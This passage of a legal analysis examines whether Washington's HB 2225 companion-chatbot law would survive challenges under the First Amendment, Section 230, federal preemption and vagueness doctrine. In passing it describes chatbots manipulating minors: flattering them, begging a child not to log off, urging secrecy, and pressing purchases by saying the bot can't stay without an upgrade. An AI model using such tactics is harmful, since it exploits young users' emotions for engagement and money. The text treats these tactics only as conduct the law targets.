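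Conway's main objection was that the company hadn't explained why the words a language model strings together are speech. The company had compared its chatbots to video game characters, which the First Amendment protects. She wanted to know how the two were alike, since the Supreme Court protected games because they communicate ideas through characters, dialogue and plot. She also cited Justice Amy Coney Barrett's doubt about whether a person has made an expressive choice when a company leaves the choice to an AI.

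Conway's ruling is weak support for Washington because it was a preliminary decision by one Florida trial judge, and the case settled before an appeals court could review it. Mondaq's *Are AI Chatbots Protected by the First Amendment?* contrasts it with *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia decision from the same year that seemed more favorable to chatbot companies. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) argues that Conway was wrong because chatbots communicate with people in words.

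The best argument for protecting chatbot output as speech is that the government could otherwise censor it. A state could, for example, forbid chatbots to criticize its governor. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free speech group, warned in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) that the government would have "almost limitless power" over what information AI systems may provide.

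Garcia's lawyers argued that output isn't speech unless it reflects a human intention to communicate a message. They cited a 1983 case in which a court said that Blackie, a talking cat, was not a person and had no right to free speech (National Constitution Center, *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*). But this argument doesn't settle the rights of the people reading the output. Thayer (2026) makes a more moderate case for regulation in *AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment*, arguing that chatbots are interactive services that respond to individual users, unlike social media's "modern public squares", and so deserve much weaker protection.

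FIRE's general argument is stronger, and courts will probably protect at least some chatbot output as speech. HB 2225 could still be valid, because states can regulate protected speech if they have a good enough reason.

Companies may also claim that their chatbots' speech is their own. Baker Botts' *xAI Sues to Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date* describes a case that could test whether a developer's design and tuning choices are protected expression. This argument would be awkward for an operator accused of manipulating minors, because the operator could hardly claim the training as its own expression while calling the chatbot's flattery an unintended result of it.

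### The notices

The notices raise a different issue, because the law requires the operator itself to say something. That issue doesn't depend on whether the chatbot's output is speech.

Washington would rely on *Zauderer* (1985), in which the Supreme Court let Ohio require lawyers who advertised "no fee unless you win" to mention that clients might still owe court costs. Under *Zauderer*, a state can require a business to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about what it sells, as long as the requirement is reasonably related to a legitimate purpose and not unduly burdensome. The statement "This chatbot is artificially generated and not human" is clearly factual and uncontroversial.

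Nobody disputes that ChatGPT isn't human, but the effects of social media on mental health are disputed. This is the main difference between Washington's disclosure and the social media warnings that NetChoice is fighting. A federal judge blocked a Colorado law requiring platforms to send minors regular pop-ups (Apel, *NetChoice scores legal win in Colorado social media warning lawsuit*). New York's law requires mental health warnings, which NetChoice calls "the state's preferred message" (Law360, *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law*). A suit over a similar California warning law (Bilyk, 2026, *‘No 1st Amend exception for CA’*) matters more for Washington, because an appeal would go to the Ninth Circuit, which also covers Washington.

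An operator's best reply is that *Zauderer* concerns advertising, while HB 2225 interrupts the conversation itself. In a role-play, the notice is a little like a reminder on every tenth page of a novel that the hero is fictional. If a court accepted this argument, Washington would probably have to satisfy strict scrutiny by proving that the notice requirement is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest.

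The notice at the start would have a fair chance of surviving even then. Repeating it to adults every three hours would be harder to justify, because most companion users already know what they are talking to and there is little evidence that reminders help them. FIRE has criticized New York's similar reminders on First Amendment grounds. But the burden is light, because HB 2225 lets the operator choose the notice's size and wording. The Ninth Circuit blocked a San Francisco health warning in 2019 because it had to fill 20% of every soda advertisement.

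### The published protocol and referral count

In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit held that part of a California law probably violated the First Amendment. That part required large social media companies to report to the state whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation, and how often they acted on such posts. The court decided that the reports were not commercial speech, because they forced companies to reveal their opinions on contentious issues, and that the requirement probably failed strict scrutiny.

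HB 2225 also makes companies explain how they handle content related to suicide. An operator could argue that its protocol reveals its views on difficult questions, such as whether a story about suicide counts as suicidal ideation. Washington would answer that the operator only has to describe a safety procedure and count messages, not give an opinion. Whether a company displayed a hotline number 11,335 times is a fact about its product. Washington probably has the better argument, although *X Corp.* makes the outcome less certain than it is for the notices.

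The Ninth Circuit has also blocked California's requirement that companies write reports assessing the risks their services pose to children. California's new chatbot law has a similar requirement and HB 2225 does not, so companies may prefer to challenge California's chatbot law first.

### Limits on what a chatbot may say

The limits on what chatbots say to minors are the most vulnerable part of HB 2225. They regulate output based on its content, so a court that treats the output as protected speech will probably apply strict scrutiny. But some of the limits are easier to defend than others.

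The limits on sexually explicit content are fairly secure. States can keep material from minors if it is obscene for them, even if adults may see it, and in 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring pornography sites to check ages. Judges may also be reluctant to side with companies over sexual material. In September, a federal judge denied xAI's request to block Minnesota's ban on AI "nudification" tools, saying that the balance "weighs heavily in favor of the state" (Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*). The limit on "suggestive dialogue" is less secure, because it could cover flirting that isn't obscene.

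The rule on soliciting gifts and purchases is also easy to defend. It limits sales pitches, which get less First Amendment protection than other speech, and none if they are misleading. A chatbot that tells a child it can't stay unless she upgrades is probably misleading her.

Bans on romance, excessive praise and encouraging secrecy are harder to defend. In 2011, the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. It refused to create a new exception for speech that might harm children, and it found that California's studies showed the games were correlated with aggression but didn't prove they caused it. HB 2225's findings cite no studies. Washington could introduce research in court, but the best experiments on manipulative replies tested adults.

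Washington's strongest argument is that it is regulating a company's tactics for keeping customers, not the ideas a chatbot expresses. That argument works better for a chatbot that begs a child not to log off than for one that plays the part of Romeo. An Arkansas law that banned harmful features on social media raised a similar issue. Bloomberg Law's *Arkansas Social Media Safety Law Blocked in Another Win for Tech* (2025) reports that a judge blocked the law, finding that it probably prohibited a substantial amount of protected speech.

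Some appeals courts have been more sympathetic to states. Johnson (2026) writes in *The Ninth Circuit Provides a Potential Roadmap for Future Child Safety Laws* that the Ninth Circuit has largely rejected NetChoice's challenges to two California laws. Johnson filed a brief supporting California in one of the cases. In June 2026, the Sixth Circuit ruled for Ohio in a case about a law restricting minors' use of social media. Mike Masnick of Techdirt calls that decision a victory for moral panic.

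One limit that protects adults is also open to challenge. It requires operators to take reasonable measures to prevent content "encouraging or describing how to commit self-harm". Minnesota's highest court ruled in 2014 that the state could punish people for assisting a suicide, including with words, but not merely for encouraging or advising it. An operator could cite that ruling, though HB 2225 may fare better because the Minnesota case involved a criminal law and human speakers.

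The law's definitions exempt a video game bot only if it can't discuss certain topics, such as mental health. An operator could argue that this condition makes the whole law depend on content, since it treats two otherwise identical bots differently based on the topics they can discuss. The Ninth Circuit rejected a similar argument about a California law on social media feeds, but that law's coverage didn't depend on topics in this way. A court that accepted the argument could still strike down only that condition, not the whole law.

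### Vagueness and "reasonable measures"

A law is unconstitutionally vague if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids, or if it invites arbitrary enforcement. Courts apply this test more strictly when a law affects speech, because people who are unsure what is legal may keep quiet. CCIA, the technology trade association, objected to the original bill as vague, and the final law is open to the same objection because it doesn't define "relationship."

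The *NetChoice* ruling is the most useful precedent for operators. It kept in place an injunction against California's ban on using "dark patterns", or manipulative designs, to lead children to do things "materially detrimental" to their well-being. The Ninth Circuit thought that wording could cover anything from financial exploitation to lost sleep or hurt feelings. A company with millions of young users could face liability because of one child's reaction.

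HB 2225 is clearer because it describes eight techniques and doesn't depend on how a particular child reacts. An operator can recognize a request for a gift or a romantic declaration, but "excessive praise" and "inappropriate emotional dependence" are much less clear. The word "including" also means unlisted techniques may count. A court could reduce the uncertainty by limiting the ban to techniques that closely resemble those eight.

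The "reasonable measures" standard helps Washington because companies already have to take reasonable care in many other areas, and one bad sentence from its chatbot doesn't automatically put an operator in violation. But the standard doesn't specify which sentences to prevent. California similarly argued that its ban covered only harm a company knew about or had reason to know about. The Ninth Circuit replied that this didn't help when the harm itself was undefined.

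Suppose an operator tests 10,000 replies and finds that three are romantic and 400 contain warm praise. It knows that it should prevent the three romantic replies. For the 400 with praise, it must guess which compliments are excessive and how much effort to stop them would count as "reasonable measures." If a court finds any of the eight items too vague, it will probably be the one on excessive praise.

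### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal law from 1996, shields online companies from liability for what other people post. If someone libels a neighbor on Facebook, the neighbor can sue that person but generally not Facebook. Section 230 overrides state laws that conflict with it.

Section 230 doesn't protect a company from liability for content that the company helped to create, even in part, so people dispute whether it covers chatbots. When ChatGPT writes a paragraph, no other person has written it, so OpenAI looks more like an author than a host. A company could reply that the model learned from other people's text and that the user's prompt shaped the answer. But novelists also learn from other books and take suggestions, and they still write their own novels.

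The company has a stronger argument for immunity when users create the characters. If someone writes a greeting for a character on Character.AI and the app shows it unchanged to a 15-year-old, a person other than the company provided that text. The immunity probably doesn't cover messages the model then composes itself, such as the character begging her not to leave.

Most of HB 2225 wouldn't be affected either way. The notices, the crisis protocol and the referral count are the operator's own duties and don't make the operator responsible for anyone else's words. Courts have also allowed some claims about a product's design. In February 2026, a California judge tentatively ruled that Section 230 didn't shield TikTok from claims over addictive features, according to Bloomberg Government's *California’s TikTok Child Addiction Suit Gets Boost From Judge* (2026).

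### The executive order

In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order aimed at state AI laws. The order can't void HB 2225 by itself, because it is an instruction to federal agencies. A federal statute can override state law, and so can a rule that an agency makes using power Congress gave it.

The order created an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department to find and challenge state laws that it considers too burdensome, according to the ABA Journal. It also directed the Commerce Department to list such laws and withhold some broadband money from states that have them. The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national standard for AI reporting and disclosure. A valid standard could override Washington's requirements for notices and a referral count, but it is doubtful that Congress gave the commission power over chatbots.

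The order's exception for child safety is narrow. The order asked White House advisers to draft a federal law that would override state AI laws but not state protections for children. It didn't tell the task force to leave those protections alone. It's also unclear whether the exception would cover HB 2225's duties toward adults.

The task force would still have to persuade a judge. It might argue that Washington is interfering with interstate commerce. The trial judge in the California case found that argument unlikely to succeed, partly because the parties had hardly briefed it. The argument would be stronger if Washington insisted on a worldwide count of crisis referrals.

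ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states were increasingly regulating AI despite the order's warning. Ferguson signed HB 2225 three months after the order, and the task force does not appear to have challenged the law.

### The bills in Congress

Congress could override HB 2225. A proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation failed in 2025, but several narrower or more complicated plans followed.

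| Proposal | What it would do | Last reported status |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act, 2025 | Apply product liability law to AI and let victims sue developers | Introduced in the Senate |
| House draft, June 2026 | Override state laws on AI development for three years | Draft by a Republican and a Democrat |
| White House offer, June 2026 | Block state AI laws in return for federal online safety laws | Under negotiation |
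| Senate draft, September 2026 | Override state AI laws, impose a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models | Under negotiation |

The AI LEAD Act, mentioned in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*, would add a federal route for victims to sue. The three 2026 proposals, by contrast, could displace state laws.

The House draft, sponsored by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026), would preempt state laws "related to AI development" for three years, as GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) describes it. That might not include HB 2225, which regulates companies that offer chatbots to the public. The legislature removed the word "develops" from the law's definition of an operator. But many companies both develop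 chatbots and offer them to the public, and OpenAI could argue that the law does relate to development because preventing manipulative replies requires it to train ChatGPT differently.

The other plans are a greater threat. *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026) reports that, in return for preemption of state AI laws, the White House offered to support the Kids Online Safety Act, federal age verification and the NO FAKES Act, which covers digital replicas of people. Parents might get stronger federal rules for social media but lose Washington's rules on chatbots. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Senate draft would also override state AI laws. How much of HB 2225 would survive either plan depends on the final wording, especially any exception for child safety or general consumer protection law.

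None of this looks imminent. At the end of October, Levy described Congress as "doing little to regulate AI", and HB 2225 takes effect in less than four weeks.

### What would survive if one duty fell

If a court finds one provision of HB 2225 invalid, the severability clause in Section 8 leaves "the remainder of the act" unaffected. The law's duties are mostly independent of one another, so the others should still work if a court strikes one down.

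| If a court struck down | These would remain |
|---|---|
| The three-hour reminder | The notice at the start, hourly reminders for minors and the rule against claiming to be human |
| The item on excessive praise | The other seven manipulative engagement techniques |
| The whole ban on manipulative techniques | Hourly notices and the limits on sexual content for minors |
| The referral count | The crisis protocol and the duty to publish its details |
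| The definition of a companion chatbot | Almost nothing, since every duty depends on it |

The clause also covers particular applications of a provision. A court could rule that Washington can't stop a teenager from rehearsing *Romeo and Juliet* with a chatbot, while still allowing the state to act against a companion app that poses as her boyfriend.

A severability clause is strong evidence of what legislators wanted, but courts also ask whether the rest of a law can work alone and whether the legislature would have passed it without the part struck down. HB 2225 should pass both tests if courts strike down only some of its protections for minors, because the basic notice and the crisis protocol are separate sections that protect users of every age.
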